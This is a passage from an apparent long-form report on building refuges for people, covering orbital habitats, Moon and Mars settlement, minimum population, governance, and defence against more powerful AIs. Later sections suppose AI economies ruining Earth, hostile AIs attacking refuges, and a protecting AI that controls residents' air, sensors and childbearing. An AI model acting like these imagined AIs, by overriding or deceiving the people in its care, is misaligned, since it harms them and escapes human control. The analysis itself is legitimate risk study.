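The number of punctures from debris and meteoroids grows with a hull's area and age. Suppose one fragment a century gets through each 1,000 square metres. The 1,000-person habitat, with 13,000 square metres of hull, would then have about 13 punctures a century and a 27% chance of going a decade without one. The real rate depends on the orbit and the hull's design. The several metres of soil that shield a deep-space habitat from radiation would also stop most fragments. A lightly built habitat in low orbit lacks this protection, and low orbit already contains much of the human-made debris, to which a growing AI economy could add a lot more.

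Radiators, docks and trusses would stay exposed in either place. The truss should have several separate load-bearing members, because if it broke, the modules would fly apart at 47 metres a second and everyone inside would become weightless.

Turyshev calculates that a hole 10 centimetres square would let a fifth of the air out of a 1,000-cubic-metre compartment in two to three minutes. If the whole living space were one open volume, losing a fifth of its air would take three to four and a half hours, but it would affect all 1,000 residents. A leak in a smaller compartment affects only a few people, but they must get out and close the door within minutes.

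Slow leaks matter more over the years. Biosphere 2 lost less than 10% of its air a year, but in a vacuum the same leaks would have let out more than half of its air in two months. Turyshev assumes that his habitat leaks 0.01% of its air a day. In orbit, that would require all the leaks in the living space to add up to a hole no more than one millimetre wide. The International Space Station has come close to this rate at times, losing between 0.06 and 0.23 kilograms a day from roughly 1,200 kilograms of air, but it has far fewer seals.

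Residents can make new oxygen from water, but they have to replace lost nitrogen from a store. The living space holds 90.8 tonnes of it, and Turyshev's yearly losses are:

- 3.32 tonnes through leaks
- 1.66 tonnes through airlocks, with 50 openings a day and 99% of the gas recovered
- 0.06 tonnes from incomplete recycling of the nitrogen in food

The total is about 5 tonnes a year. If the airlocks recovered only 95% of their gas, they alone would lose 8.3 tonnes a year. These figures exclude the farm's air, which would add another 8.3 tonnes a year at the same leak rate and nitrogen pressure. Replacing the original 5 tonnes plus the farm's losses for a century would take about 1,300 tonnes, which is practical to store as a liquid as long as the seals don't get worse with age.

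### What people have built by late 2026

The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes, and one proposed shielded habitat for 1,000 people would weigh 480 times as much. The station does not spin, and no crew has lived in one with Earth-like gravity. In 1966 the crew of Gemini 11 tethered their capsule to another spacecraft and slowly rotated the pair, which produced less than a thousandth of Earth's gravity. On a 1998 space shuttle flight, four astronauts took turns in a small centrifuge, and some of their balance reflexes held up better than usual.

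Some of the building work has been tested on a small scale. On the ground, three robots operated for around 100 hours to assemble a structure about a metre in size from identical units. In another test, in a vacuum and reduced gravity, 69 of 70 attempted laser welds succeeded. A hull needs far greater reliability. Turyshev calculates that if a structure depends on 4,000 joints and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden critical flaw, there is a 33% chance that at least one is flawed.

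He thinks experiments with controlled gravity are credible within 10 to 20 years, and lists docking, emergency stops and repairs during rotation among the next things to demonstrate. The supply of material is further behind, because nobody ships soil or metal in bulk from the Moon or an asteroid yet. Sending the whole habitat from Earth would take about 2,000 deliveries of 100 tonnes each.

An AI economy with mines in space could easily supply the mass. The world's steelworks already produce 200,000 tonnes in about an hour. AIs friendly to humans might therefore need to use such a mine only briefly, if its owners agreed to share it.

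## Relocating people to the Moon or Mars

Settlers on the Moon or Mars could shield their homes with soil dug up nearby, whereas an orbital habitat for 1,000 people needs at least 170,000 tonnes of soil shipped in. But the settlers would have to live with the local gravity, and nobody knows whether children can grow up healthy in it.

### Conditions on the Moon and Mars

Most of the figures in this table come from Turyshev:

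| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity compared with Earth's | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Air | None | Mostly carbon dioxide, at 0.6% of Earth's pressure |
| Water | Ice near the poles, in uncertain amounts | Thick buried ice at middle latitudes |
| Nitrogen | Traces in polar soil | 2.6% of the thin air |
| Sunlight compared with Earth's orbit | The same, with 14-day nights at most sites | 43%, and less when there is dust in the air |
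| Wait for a radio reply from Earth | 2.6 seconds | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Journey from Earth | About three days | Six to nine months, with a launch opportunity every 26 months |

Mars has a better water supply than the Moon. *Mars Seed* (Stork, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a design for making habitats from Martian materials, describes nearly pure ice at least 100 metres thick under a few metres of soil. It proposes melting the ice in place with hot water and pumping it up, as polar stations have done for decades. A well with 750 kilograms of equipment could supply up to 400 litres a day, five times what the 1,000 residents of Turyshev's habitat would lose from their wastewater. To get 100 tonnes of water a year from ice mixed into soil, a plant would have to process 2,500 tonnes of soil that was 5% ice, or 12,500 tonnes that was 1% ice.

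Both places can supply oxygen. The MOXIE device on NASA's Perseverance rover has made it from Martian air at up to 12 grams an hour. The 1,000 residents would breathe 35 kilograms an hour. If they recycled 98% of it, they would need 0.7 kilograms of new oxygen an hour, which is 58 times MOXIE's highest rate. On the Moon, oxygen could come from the mineral ilmenite. In one model, a plant that extracts it uses 24.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, so producing 0.7 kilograms an hour would take about 17 kilowatts.

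Nitrogen is easier to get on Mars than on the Moon. A plant that captured 80% of the nitrogen in the Martian air passing through it could replace the 5 tonnes the habitat loses each year by drawing in 0.8 cubic metres of air a second. That is less than a tenth of the ordinary ventilation rate for 1,000 people. Researchers have detected ammonia in material thrown up from the Moon's polar soil, but nobody has shown that there is enough to mine, so lunar settlers would probably have to import their nitrogen.

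Dust is a problem on both the Moon and Mars because it wears out seals and gets into people's lungs. In one of Turyshev's examples, the force holding a two-micrometre grain to a surface on the Moon is more than 100,000 times the grain's weight, so gravity is far too weak to pull it off. NASA limits fine Martian dust to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre of air, for stays of up to 30 days. If people came in from outside 50 times a day through a 1,000-cubic-metre compartment that cleaned its air six times an hour, each person could bring in at most 0.29 grams of breathable dust per entry to stay within that limit. NASA assumes about 1 gram, so most of the dust would have to stay on suits kept outside the living space.

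Martian soil also contains perchlorates, salts that can interfere with the thyroid gland. The Phoenix lander measured about 0.4–0.6% perchlorate in the soil at its landing site. In an experiment with imitation Martian soil, heating the soil to 470 °C removed nearly all the perchlorate, as did washing it three times and distilling the water. Heating takes about 100 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Microbes that break down perchlorate improved at this over three rounds but had almost stopped working by the fourth. Settlers could avoid most of this problem by growing their crops in water.

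The journey to Mars is a health risk. A six-month trip would expose each passenger to about 330 millisieverts of radiation, and a slower route to about 480, based on the levels the Curiosity rover measured on its way there. NASA's career limit is 600. After six months in orbit, astronauts need about 30 days on Earth to regain most of their mobility, so machines should already be running the settlement when people arrive.

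The Moon's great advantage is that help from Earth is only days away, but that help might not be available if people were fleeing the Earth's surface.

### How much soil a Martian home needs

Turyshev chose a limit of 10 millisieverts a year from cosmic rays, half the limit that Globus and Strout used for orbital settlements. A published simulation gives these yearly doses under Martian soil:

| Cover (tonnes per square metre) | Dose (millisieverts a year) |
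|---|---|
| 0 | 232 |
| 2.8 | 81 |
| 5.6 | 15 |
| 8.4 | 2.9 |

Interpolating between the last two rows gives about 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre for a dose of 10 millisieverts, or 63,000 tonnes per hectare. That is about 4.2 metres of loose soil or 2.2 metres of solid rock. Covering 25 square metres of space for each of 1,000 people would take 157,000 tonnes, and covering their crops too would bring the total to 472,000 tonnes. These figures don't apply to the Moon, which has no air and different soil.

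On Mars, a layer of soil this thick presses down on the roof with about 23 kilopascals. Indoor air at normal pressure pushes up more than four times as hard, so the soil's weight isn't enough to counter that pressure. The building needs a hull strong enough to hold the air in, and it must also be able to support the soil if the air escapes.

Residents under exactly this much soil would get their whole 10 millisieverts indoors. With 8.4 tonnes per square metre, they could spend 272 hours a year outside, or about 45 minutes a day. A full-time outdoor job would take 2,000 hours a year, more than seven times that limit, so robots would have to do most of the outdoor work.

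### Living in weak gravity

The only people who have lived in weak gravity are the 12 Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon, and none of them stayed much longer than three days. Weightlessness does lasting damage; in one study of 17 astronauts, nine had not fully regained the bone density in their shins a year after returning to Earth. A third of Earth's gravity might be enough to prevent much of this damage, though the best evidence so far comes from mice.

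Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues sent 24 male mice to the International Space Station for about four weeks (*0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, 2026). Some were weightless, and the others lived in a centrifuge at 0.33, 0.67 or 1 times Earth's gravity.

Front-paw grip weakened in the weightless mice and in those at 0.33 g, but not in those at 0.67 g or 1 g. The soleus, a calf muscle that works constantly against gravity, weighed less at 0.33 g than at 1 g. Its fibres kept most of their thickness, but some of its endurance fibres changed into a type that tires sooner. At 0.67 g the mix of fibres stayed normal.

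Nobody has tested Martian gravity, which is 0.38 g, but it is much closer to the level that failed to keep the mice's muscles healthy than to the 0.67 g that succeeded. Most comparisons used only five or six mice per group, and the experiment lasted only a month. Even at 0.67 g, the mice's blood chemistry differed from that of mice at 1 g, so healthy muscles don't prove that the rest of the body is unaffected.

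*Lunar gravity prevents skeletal muscle atrophy but not myofiber type shift* reports an earlier experiment in which one-sixth of Earth's gravity, as on the Moon, prevented muscle wasting but did not stop muscle fibers from changing type. This does not fit well with the newer finding that twice as much gravity protected muscle only partly. The difference may be due to the experiments' small groups and separate flights. Bone did worse than muscle. After 25 or 26 days at lunar gravity, mice had 28–30% less spongy bone at the lower end of the thighbone than mice on the ground.

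There is even less evidence about having children. No woman has been pregnant in space, and no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood there. Turyshev cites a review that found only 16 suitable studies of human reproductive health in space or in simulations of it, most of them about hormones, menstruation or sperm. Experiments with animals have covered separate stages:

- Two-cell mouse embryos developed normally enough on the space station to reach the stage just before they would attach to the womb.
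- Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for up to five years and ten months produced young after fertilization on Earth.
- Rats have spent part of their pregnancies in orbit and been studied with their young after landing.
- Female mice that spent 42 days in orbit could still become pregnant afterwards, but their daughters had fewer litters and their granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve.

The last result is worrying, but weightlessness may not be the cause. The mothers had also gone through radiation, launch and landing.

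Good evidence about people would take a long time to collect. Even 300 births without a particular defect would show with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1% of babies. Finding out whether those children grow up healthy and can have children themselves would take decades. Parents would also be taking the risk on behalf of children who can't consent.

A settlement could add to the local gravity by carrying people around a circular track on the surface. At two turns a minute, a track on Mars would need a radius of 207 metres to produce Earth's gravity. Its floor would tilt 68 degrees from level, because the spin pushes people sideways while the planet pulls them down. On the Moon, the radius would be 221 metres and the tilt 81 degrees. The track would need dust-resistant bearings and a thick roof to block radiation. Short sessions are unlikely to be enough, since half an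 hour a day in a centrifuge did not fully protect volunteers in a 60-day bed-rest study. Pregnant women and children might have to live on the track, in which case an orbital habitat might be simpler.

### What local materials can replace

Soil for shielding is the easiest import to avoid. Bringing in enough for one hectare would take 630 deliveries of 100 tonnes each, whereas digging it up takes machines that already exist as prototypes. Manufactured goods are harder. Turyshev's plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year, but needs 16 tonnes of imports to keep going, also takes a lot of imports to get started. Over ten years the settlement would otherwise import 1,000 tonnes of these goods. If the plant takes three years to reach full output, the settlement still imports 419 tonnes:

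- 123 tonnes for the plant and its power supply
- 150 tonnes of finished products while output is building up
- 85 tonnes of materials that the plant can't get locally
- 61 tonnes of replacement parts and other support

Delays would greatly reduce the ten-year total, which would be 644 tonnes if the plant took eight years to reach full output. All these numbers depend on Turyshev's assumptions about a plant that nobody has built.

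He expects settlers to start with soil cover and roads, then make bricks, water and oxygen, and later metals and glass. Settlers would need to import seals, valves, precision bearings, sensors, catalysts, membranes, solar cells, reactor fuel and electronics from Earth for much longer. Most of these items would be hard to make in any sealed refuge, so moving to Mars would help with the supply of bulk materials but not of parts.

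*Mars Seed* shows how far a small package of equipment might go. A spacecraft lands 20 tonnes of machinery, including a 40-kilowatt reactor, before any people arrive. The process then works as follows:

1. Electricity splits carbon dioxide from the air into carbon monoxide and oxygen. A second machine combines the carbon monoxide with water to make acetic acid, the acid in vinegar.
2. Water dissolves nutrients out of Martian soil.
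3. Bacteria feed on the acid and nutrients, and store plastic until it makes up about 70% of their dry weight.
4. A large printer mixes half of the bacteria with soil and builds a curved shell. The plastic from the other half becomes an airtight liner.
5. Rovers pile two metres of soil on top.

The equipment makes 10 kilograms of plastic a day, enough to build a 75-square-metre home for two people about every 130 days. After two launch opportunities, or roughly 50 months, it has built 870 square metres. A simpler printer and a supply of plastic with the same total mass of 20 tonnes would build 810 square metres, so the gain by then is only 7%. The gain grows later because the equipment keeps working after the imported plastic would have run out, and over ten years it builds 2,100 square metres.

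The homes would suit a visiting crew better than a permanent population. Two metres of loose soil provides 3 tonnes of shielding per square metre, less than half of what Turyshev's limit requires. According to the simulation he used, residents would receive about 72 millisieverts of radiation a year. More soil would be easy to find, but the printed shell would have to carry twice the weight.

The design also relies on Earth for spare membranes for the acid-making equipment, and it leaves out the rigid fittings for airlocks and valves. Production would stop when the machines wore out. Much of the process is also at an early stage. The plastic yield comes from a 5-litre test, while the design calls for four 1,000-litre tanks, and researchers have purified the plastic by the proposed method only a few grams at a time.

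### Where the space programmes stand

No government or company is close to moving 1,000 people to the Moon or Mars. In October 2026, NASA was planning a Moon base and a crewed landing in as little as two years (ABC News, *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base*, 2026). The next mission, Artemis III, is a test in orbit planned for 2027. *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, 2026) describes NASA's November update on the work leading up to it. Artemis IV would then put two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028.

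NASA presents these landings as steps towards a long-term presence (Beckinger, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, 2026). The agency has yet to choose a lander. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for tests of the SpaceX and Blue Origin vehicles.

SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship rocket, which must refuel in orbit before going to the Moon. A March 2026 audit cited by Turyshev describes more than ten tanker flights for one landing, and at that time SpaceX had not yet demonstrated the refuelling. The company long put Mars first, but in February 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which he thought possible in under ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars.

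China's human spaceflight agency said in 2025 that it was on course to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. It tested its lander on the ground that August. China also plans to build a lunar research station with Russia and other partners in the 2030s.

Moving people to Mars is further off than moving them to the Moon. The heaviest robotic landers on Mars have weighed about a tonne, but a crewed mission would need to land about 20 tonnes at a time. Turyshev thinks a first crew might arrive between 2036 and 2046 if the uncrewed missions before it go well, but has low confidence in this. AIs able to run whole economies could get people there much sooner if enough of them had that goal.

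### The case for staying on a damaged Earth

People who plan refuges often object that however badly Earth is damaged, it will probably still be easier to live on than Mars. Turyshev makes a similar point about food, noting that protected farms on Earth keep the planet's pressure, gravity and accessible water. The argument is strong because most disasters leave these things alone:

- **Gravity** stays the same, so children can grow up in the conditions their bodies evolved for.
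- **Pressure** stays close to normal even if the air is poisonous. Biosphere 2's walls had to withstand a difference of less than 8 pascals, while a Martian home with normal air inside must withstand about 12,000 times as much.
- **Shielding** comes from 10 tonnes of air above every square metre, more than Turyshev's Martian homes get from their soil.
- **Raw materials** are close at hand. A cubic metre of Earth's air holds about 3,600 times as much nitrogen as a cubic metre of Martian air, and abandoned cities are full of refined metal and spare parts.

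Human-friendly AIs could also supply an enclave on Earth by truck, at any time of year.

If the danger is poisoned air, the argument clearly holds. An enclave on Earth would need airtight walls and scrubbers, while a Mars settlement would need both and a pressure hull. The argument also holds if the air loses its oxygen, since the residents of either refuge would have to make their own. A swarm of solar collectors that blocked Earth's sunlight could also darken Mars, in which case moving there would not help.

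A hot surface would narrow Earth's advantage over Mars. Radiators work well on Mars because it is so cold, while an underground refuge on Earth might have to pump its heat up into hot air. With a surface at 50 °C, the pumping would add less than a quarter to the habitat's power demand, and supplying that extra power is much easier than building a new home on another planet. Earth remains the better choice as long as there is cool rock to live in and the cooling equipment on the surface keeps working.

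A runaway greenhouse would reverse the result, making Mars far easier to live on than Earth. Earth's surface would reach about 1,400 kelvins, and the evaporated oceans would exert about 270 times the pressure of today's air. Rock 500 metres down would hardly warm in the first century, though it would be about 50 °C hotter after a thousand years. The residents' own heat would become a problem much sooner. Pumping it up to the surface would take more than 80 megawatts, if such a pump could be built at all, and storing it in the surrounding rock would work for only a few decades.

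The argument also fails if machines dig up the crust everywhere, because then no site on Earth is safe.

### Whether distance would protect the settlers

Both disasters that make Mars the better home require industry to grow enormously, and an industry that large might spread beyond Earth. Mars has about as much surface as Earth has land, so machines mining at the same rate would strip it just as fast. The Moon may be even more useful for this industry, because its weak gravity and lack of air make it easy to launch material into space. Robots don't need air, food or a safe place to raise children, so they could spread across either place long before a human settlement became independent.

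Distance therefore protects people only if the harmful industry stays on Earth, or if the settlers can keep it away from their new home. It might stay away if shipping costs outweighed the value of minerals elsewhere, or if human-friendly AIs had bargained for a planet to be left alone. But the industry could also move into space for energy and metals and leave Earth to recover. In that case, people who stayed on Earth would be safer than those who left.

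## How many people a refuge could hold and how they would live

Turyshev's habitat uses 19.5 megawatts for 1,000 residents, or about 20 kilowatts each. Housing all 8 billion people this way would take 160 terawatts (trillion watts), about eight times humanity's present energy use. It would also take 240 billion tonnes of equipment, roughly the weight of 120 years of steel production, and another 12 billion tonnes a year for replacements. A refuge is much more likely to save a few thousand people than all of humanity.

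### Room for everyone

Many people could manage with less than a sealed habitat. If the planet were 10 °C warmer, they would need cooled buildings. If the air were poisoned but sunlight were normal, they could grow food in airtight greenhouses. Using sunlight instead of lamps would save about a third of the 20 kilowatts.

Whether everyone could have full protection depends on how large the AI economy has grown. Sealed housing for every person alive would take 160 terawatts. If the economy used a thousand times as much energy as humanity does today, that would be only 0.8% of the total, and human-friendly AIs with a 1% share could supply it. But pollution or the loss of farmland might ruin the surface when the economy used only ten times as much energy as today. Sealed housing for everyone would then take 80% of the total, far more than a minority of AIs could supply.

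A 1,000-person refuge has room for one person in 8 million, and a hundred of them would hold one in 80,000. Turyshev treats maintaining a population that keeps humanity going as a different goal from evacuating most people on Earth. By his figures, a million residents would need 30 million tonnes of equipment, 1.5 million tonnes of replacements a year and 19.5 gigawatts of power, yet they would be only about one in 8,000 of the people alive today.

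### Who gets a place

Jebari would fill his underground refuges by a random draft, like American jury duty. Each would hold about 150 people aged 18 to 40, because the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that one person can maintain stable relationships with about that many others. Screening would exclude people with strong antisocial tendencies, and a few engineers, doctors, psychologists and growers would join the draftees. Crews would rotate because Jebari expects hardly anyone to agree to spend a lifetime inside. If the surface never recovered, the crew on duty when disaster struck would have to stay for good.

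Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, suggests populating a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a handful of survivors could not run an industrial society and would have to start again from foraging. That makes sense if the residents will eventually return to a healthy Earth, but in a permanent sealed habitat they would have nothing to forage and would depend on complicated machines from the first day.

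A pure lottery is fair but leaves skills to chance. A random 1,000 people from a rich country would include about four doctors, possibly none of them a surgeon. The organizers could reserve places for essential skills and draw lots among the people who have them, but if 120 specialists each brought three relatives, they would fill 480 of the 1,000 places. Excluding relatives would make recruitment harder, and taking only people aged 18 to 40 would create another problem, because the founders would all grow old within about two decades of each other.

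### How long it takes to build

Wear slows the building of the habitat, or prevents its completion if too little equipment arrives each year. With 3,000 of the 30,000 tonnes already in place, Turyshev's formula gives these times:

| New equipment per year | Time to reach 30,000 tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | Never |
| 2,000 tonnes | 26 years |
| 3,000 tonnes | 13 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 3 years |
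| 30,000 tonnes | 11 months |

The 13 years become 11 with the longest equipment lifetimes he considers and 60 with the shortest.

AI-run industry on Earth could easily reach the bottom of this table. By weight, the whole habitat equals about eight minutes of the world's steel production. Away from Earth, the time depends on how fast factories can build more factories:

yearly growth = share of output reinvested × output per tonne of factory − share that wears out

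Metzger and colleagues' small lunar factory is planned to produce 3.2 times its own weight a year. If it could make every part it needed and put all its output into new factories, with 5% wearing out each year, its capacity would grow tenfold in about nine months. At Turyshev's more cautious figure of 0.29 times its weight a year, this would take nine and a half years.

The orbits of Earth and Mars also limit how soon people could settle on Mars. Turyshev calculates that if robots landed first and ran the site for six months before a crew set out, the crew could arrive no sooner than 2.9 years after the robots' launch, or 5 years if the robots ran it for 687 days. If 100 landers each delivered 20 tonnes at every launch opportunity, bringing all the equipment and initial supplies from Earth would take 16 opportunities, spread over more than 32 years. If the settlers' machines made 90% of the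 equipment on Mars, two opportunities would be enough.

Shielding is easier to speed up. Moving 157,000 tonnes of Martian soil at 100 tonnes a day takes 4.3 years, but ten times as many diggers could do it in about five months.

Testing is the hardest part to speed up, because a replacement crop takes months to grow and some faults in sealed buildings take years to appear. AI-run industry might finish an enclave on Earth within a year or two, but its first residents would have to find out whether it kept working for longer than that.

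### Why estimates of the smallest population differ

Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors living close together. He calls the number somewhat arbitrary, but supports it with genetic evidence that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. Those groups had fertile land or good hunting. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias also points out that the evidence includes only groups that succeeded, because those that died out left no genetic trace. In the commenter's informal simulation, a population needed about 500 people to survive even in a very benign environment. Some populations lasted for centuries before dying out, so a refuge could seem healthy for generations while it was failing.

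In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) reached almost the same number as Hanson by a completely different method, simulating a 6,300-year voyage to a planet of the nearest star in a ship with room for 500. For each year of the voyage, their program, introduced in *HERITAGE* (2017), works out who dies and pairs unrelated men and women at random. Women can have children between the ages of 32 and 40. While the ship holds fewer than 450 people, each woman may have three children on average. Above that, new pregnancies stop until deaths make room.

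About half of the simulated voyages succeeded with 50 founders, 94–98% succeeded with 68 founders, and all 100 succeeded with 98 founders. At 95% confidence, 100 successes in 100 voyages can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3%. The model includes a disaster that kills 30% of the people, but it happens in year 2500, when any surviving population has already filled the ship. Marin and Beluffi acknowledge that an earlier disaster could be fatal. They call 98 a lower limit because their model leaves out mutation and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small groups.

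In their most useful result, even a population with 14,000 founders died out after about 1,300 years when women had a fixed average of two children, within a narrower age range. Two is too few because some women are infertile and some people die young. Turyshev calculates that if 95% of girls reach adulthood and 90% of those women have children, mothers must have an average of 2.34 children to keep the population steady.

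*Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommends a much larger population of 40,000, including 23,400 potential parents, for a voyage of only five generations. This allows for at least one severe catastrophe along the way. Smith wants the travellers to arrive in good health rather than "just squeak by", according to *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes a lower figure from Smith of 10,000 people, which would be enough to survive a bad outbreak of disease and still arrive with a good deal of genetic diversity.

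| Estimate | People | Genetics | Accidents | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 100 | Similar to past founding groups | None after the original disaster and collapse | Foraging at first |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | No children between relatives | One, after the ship has filled up | Left out |
| Smith | 40,000 | High diversity throughout | At least one severe catastrophe | Not part of the estimate |

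A standard formula helps explain the gap. Inbreeding is the chance that a person inherits two copies of the same ancestral gene. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. In a population that starts with unrelated founders and has N breeding adults who pair at random,

average inbreeding = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2N)^generations

A group of 100 might have 40 breeding adults. After five generations, its average inbreeding would be 6%, about the same as if everyone's parents were first cousins. After 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, it would be 40%. With 400 breeding adults, a plausible number for the 1,000-person habitat, average inbreeding would be 4.9% after 40 generations. Turyshev estimates from historical death rates that this level of inbreeding would lower survival by about 7–12%. Smith's 23,400 potential parents would have almost no inbreeding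 after five generations, so most of that number is a margin for surviving catastrophes and maintaining diversity.

A thousand people seem to be enough to avoid serious inbreeding for centuries, if births keep pace with deaths and no disaster kills most of the group. Frozen sperm or embryos could add diversity cheaply. Hanson suggests that one fertile woman might then be the only survivor needed, but she would have nobody to help her give birth, repair the freezer or raise the children.

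The comment on Overcoming Bias suggests that a small group's chance of survival might rise by about 1 in 10,000 with each member. By that estimate, splitting people among several refuges would only slightly lower the chance that anyone survives. A single group of 1,000 would have a 10% chance, and ten separate groups of 100 would have a 9.6% chance that at least one survived. A local fire or leak would be less likely to kill everyone if they were split up, but each small group would struggle to find enough skilled workers.

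### Filling the jobs

Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, based his estimate on work instead of genes. In a 2020 paper, he compared the hours of work settlers on Mars would have available with the hours they would need to stay alive. A larger group needs fewer hours per person, because one furnace or one expert can serve everybody. He estimated that 110 people is the smallest group that would have enough hours. That number depends on how much work people can share and how simply they are willing to live. A group of 110 could not run the industries that a permanent sealed habitat needs.

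Continuous jobs use up people quickly. A year has 8,760 hours, and Turyshev assumes that one person works 1,800 of them after leave, training and absences. Staffing one post day and night therefore takes

8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 4.87 people

If 60% of its residents worked, a refuge of 100 people could fill only 12 such posts, a tenth as many as the 1,000-person habitat, and would have no workers left for anything else. Robots could take over some of the work.

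Some specialists would get too little practice. A refuge with a steady population of 1,000 would have about 13 births a year. Five obstetricians sharing shifts would each deliver fewer than three babies a year and might go years without a difficult delivery. One or two on call would each get more practice, but the refuge would have no obstetrician available if they fell ill.

There are also barely enough young people to train as replacements, since only about 13 come of age each year. Turyshev shows how long the effects of a temporary drop in births can last. If births fall by a quarter for five years, the total population shrinks by only 1.7% at first. Twenty years later, a quarter fewer people reach adulthood each year, and because there are fewer parents, births fall again.

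### Evidence from people in confinement

In the Mars-500 experiment in Moscow, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft for 520 days in 2010–11. It had about 550 cubic metres, or 92 per man, slightly less than in Turyshev's habitat. Mathias Basner and colleagues found in 2014 that two of the men accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts. One man had symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two others showed no distress or disturbed behaviour. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other.

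Antarctic stations provide a larger sample. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues examined 313 men and women who had spent a winter at American stations in the 1990s, and about 5% had a psychiatric disorder. At that rate, about 50 people in a refuge of 1,000 would have one. Lack of sleep would make things worse. Turyshev describes an experiment in which people limited to four or six hours of sleep a night for two weeks did steadily worse on mental tests, without fully realizing how impaired they were.

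These results probably understate the strain. The volunteers were adults who had passed medical or psychological screening, and they knew when they would get out and that their families were alive. The Mars-500 crew spent a combined eight and a half years or so in confinement. A refuge with 1,000 residents would exceed that total in just over three days.

Residents of a large refuge can choose their friends and avoid people they dislike more easily than members of a small crew can. Jebari recommends plenty of space, indoor gardens, exercise and useful work for everyone. Turyshev adds privacy, quiet and protected hours for sleep, but notes that no population size is known to guarantee that people will get along. He also argues that residents must be able to report mental illness without risking their access to care or essential supplies.

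### Who controls the air

Whoever runs the air supply has enormous power over the residents. Without carbon dioxide removal, carbon dioxide in the habitat's air exceeds NASA's limit in 16 hours. In an unventilated bedroom of 25 cubic metres with one person inside, it exceeds the limit in four hours. An owner or the few technicians on a night shift could therefore threaten a whole district by closing a valve.

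A company that owns the refuge may also be the only employer and hold everyone's medical records. Turyshev warns that such control can become coercive. The company could also go bankrupt or split into factions, as Biosphere 2's managers did, so he wants a plan for someone else to take over. He also proposes guaranteed minimum services, independent medical and safety inspectors, and a way for residents to take part in decisions and settle disputes.

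A ruler can claim that safety requires obedience, and sometimes this is true, because a serious air leak leaves no time for a vote. Too much discussion can also drain supplies. If arguments delay the restart of the wastewater plant by five days, the residents use up 20 tonnes of their clean water reserve. A sensible compromise is to let the person on duty seal doors and shut down machines immediately, with a public record and a right of appeal afterwards.

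A refuge also needs rules for opening its outer door. Jebari considers a temporary automatic lock that would stop residents from rushing out after a disaster, or a majority vote before anyone opens the door. He thinks we can't yet choose between them because too little is known about how people would react. If the air outside were poisoned, a simple majority vote in a refuge of 1,000 could let 501 people endanger the other 499. An airlock would let individuals leave without exposing everyone else, though they might have nowhere to go.

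A protecting AI might treat residents better than a company or a ruler would, but residents would have less power to resist it. Workers can pressure a human boss by striking, but not an AI whose robots do all the work. The AI might also put residents' survival ahead of their freedom and decide who may have children. If it controlled every sensor, residents could not check whether the surface was still dangerous.

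Engineering could divide some of this power. Each district could have its own air plant, with manual controls that no central computer can override, and residents could keep their own instruments for testing the air outside. In a sealed home, about 8 kilograms of lithium hydroxide per person would absorb a week's carbon dioxide, which would at least give people time to negotiate. Several refuges under different managers would offer more protection, because residents could move if one became oppressive. Moving between refuges would also reduce inbreeding.

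### Children born inside

Unlike the founders, children born in a refuge can't choose whether to live there. If the population stays at 1,000, with ages spread evenly up to 75, then after about 38 years half the residents will have been born inside. After 75 years, none of the founders will be alive.

No child consents to being born, and parents have often raised children in dangerous places. Life in a decent refuge could be well worth living, especially if the alternative was human extinction. But children born there would be unable to leave, and the refuge might need particular children to become reactor operators or surgeons. It might also need them to have children of their own.

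Turyshev argues that when adults accept a risk for themselves, this neither counts as consent for their children nor justifies forcing anyone to reproduce. But voluntary births might be too few to maintain the population. In many rich countries, women now have about 1.5 children on average. At that rate, with 95% of girls reaching adulthood, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last, and a population of 1,000 would fall to about 360 after three generations.

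The refuge could make parenthood easier with larger homes, shared childcare and less work for parents. Robots could fill the jobs that a smaller population left empty. Starting with several thousand people would give residents more time to reverse a population decline without forcing anyone to have children. Young people could train for more than one occupation, and they could vote on the refuge's rules as soon as they were adults. If there were other refuges, they could also have the right to move to one.

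## Defending a refuge against more powerful AIs

AIs that control most of the world's industry could destroy even a well-built refuge. Its protectors, the human-friendly AIs, hold only a minority of total power. They face three dangers:

- a deliberate attack, by AIs that want the residents dead or want to hurt their protectors
- encroachment by industry that has nothing against people but wants the site, its minerals or its sunlight
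- failure of the protectors, who might lose power, change their aims or break down

Encroachment is the threat that best fits the scenario of competing AI economies, since the machines in that scenario ruin farmland only because they have no use for it. It is also the easiest threat to prevent, because an industry that needs land or metal can often get them elsewhere, while an attacker who wants to kill the refuge's occupants has no alternative target.

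### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead argues that building a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when nobody else could. He thinks a refuge would fail against runaway AI, which he groups with alien invasion as a hostile force so powerful that it "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He also expects refuges to help little against very long-term environmental damage, because the occupants would have nowhere to return to.

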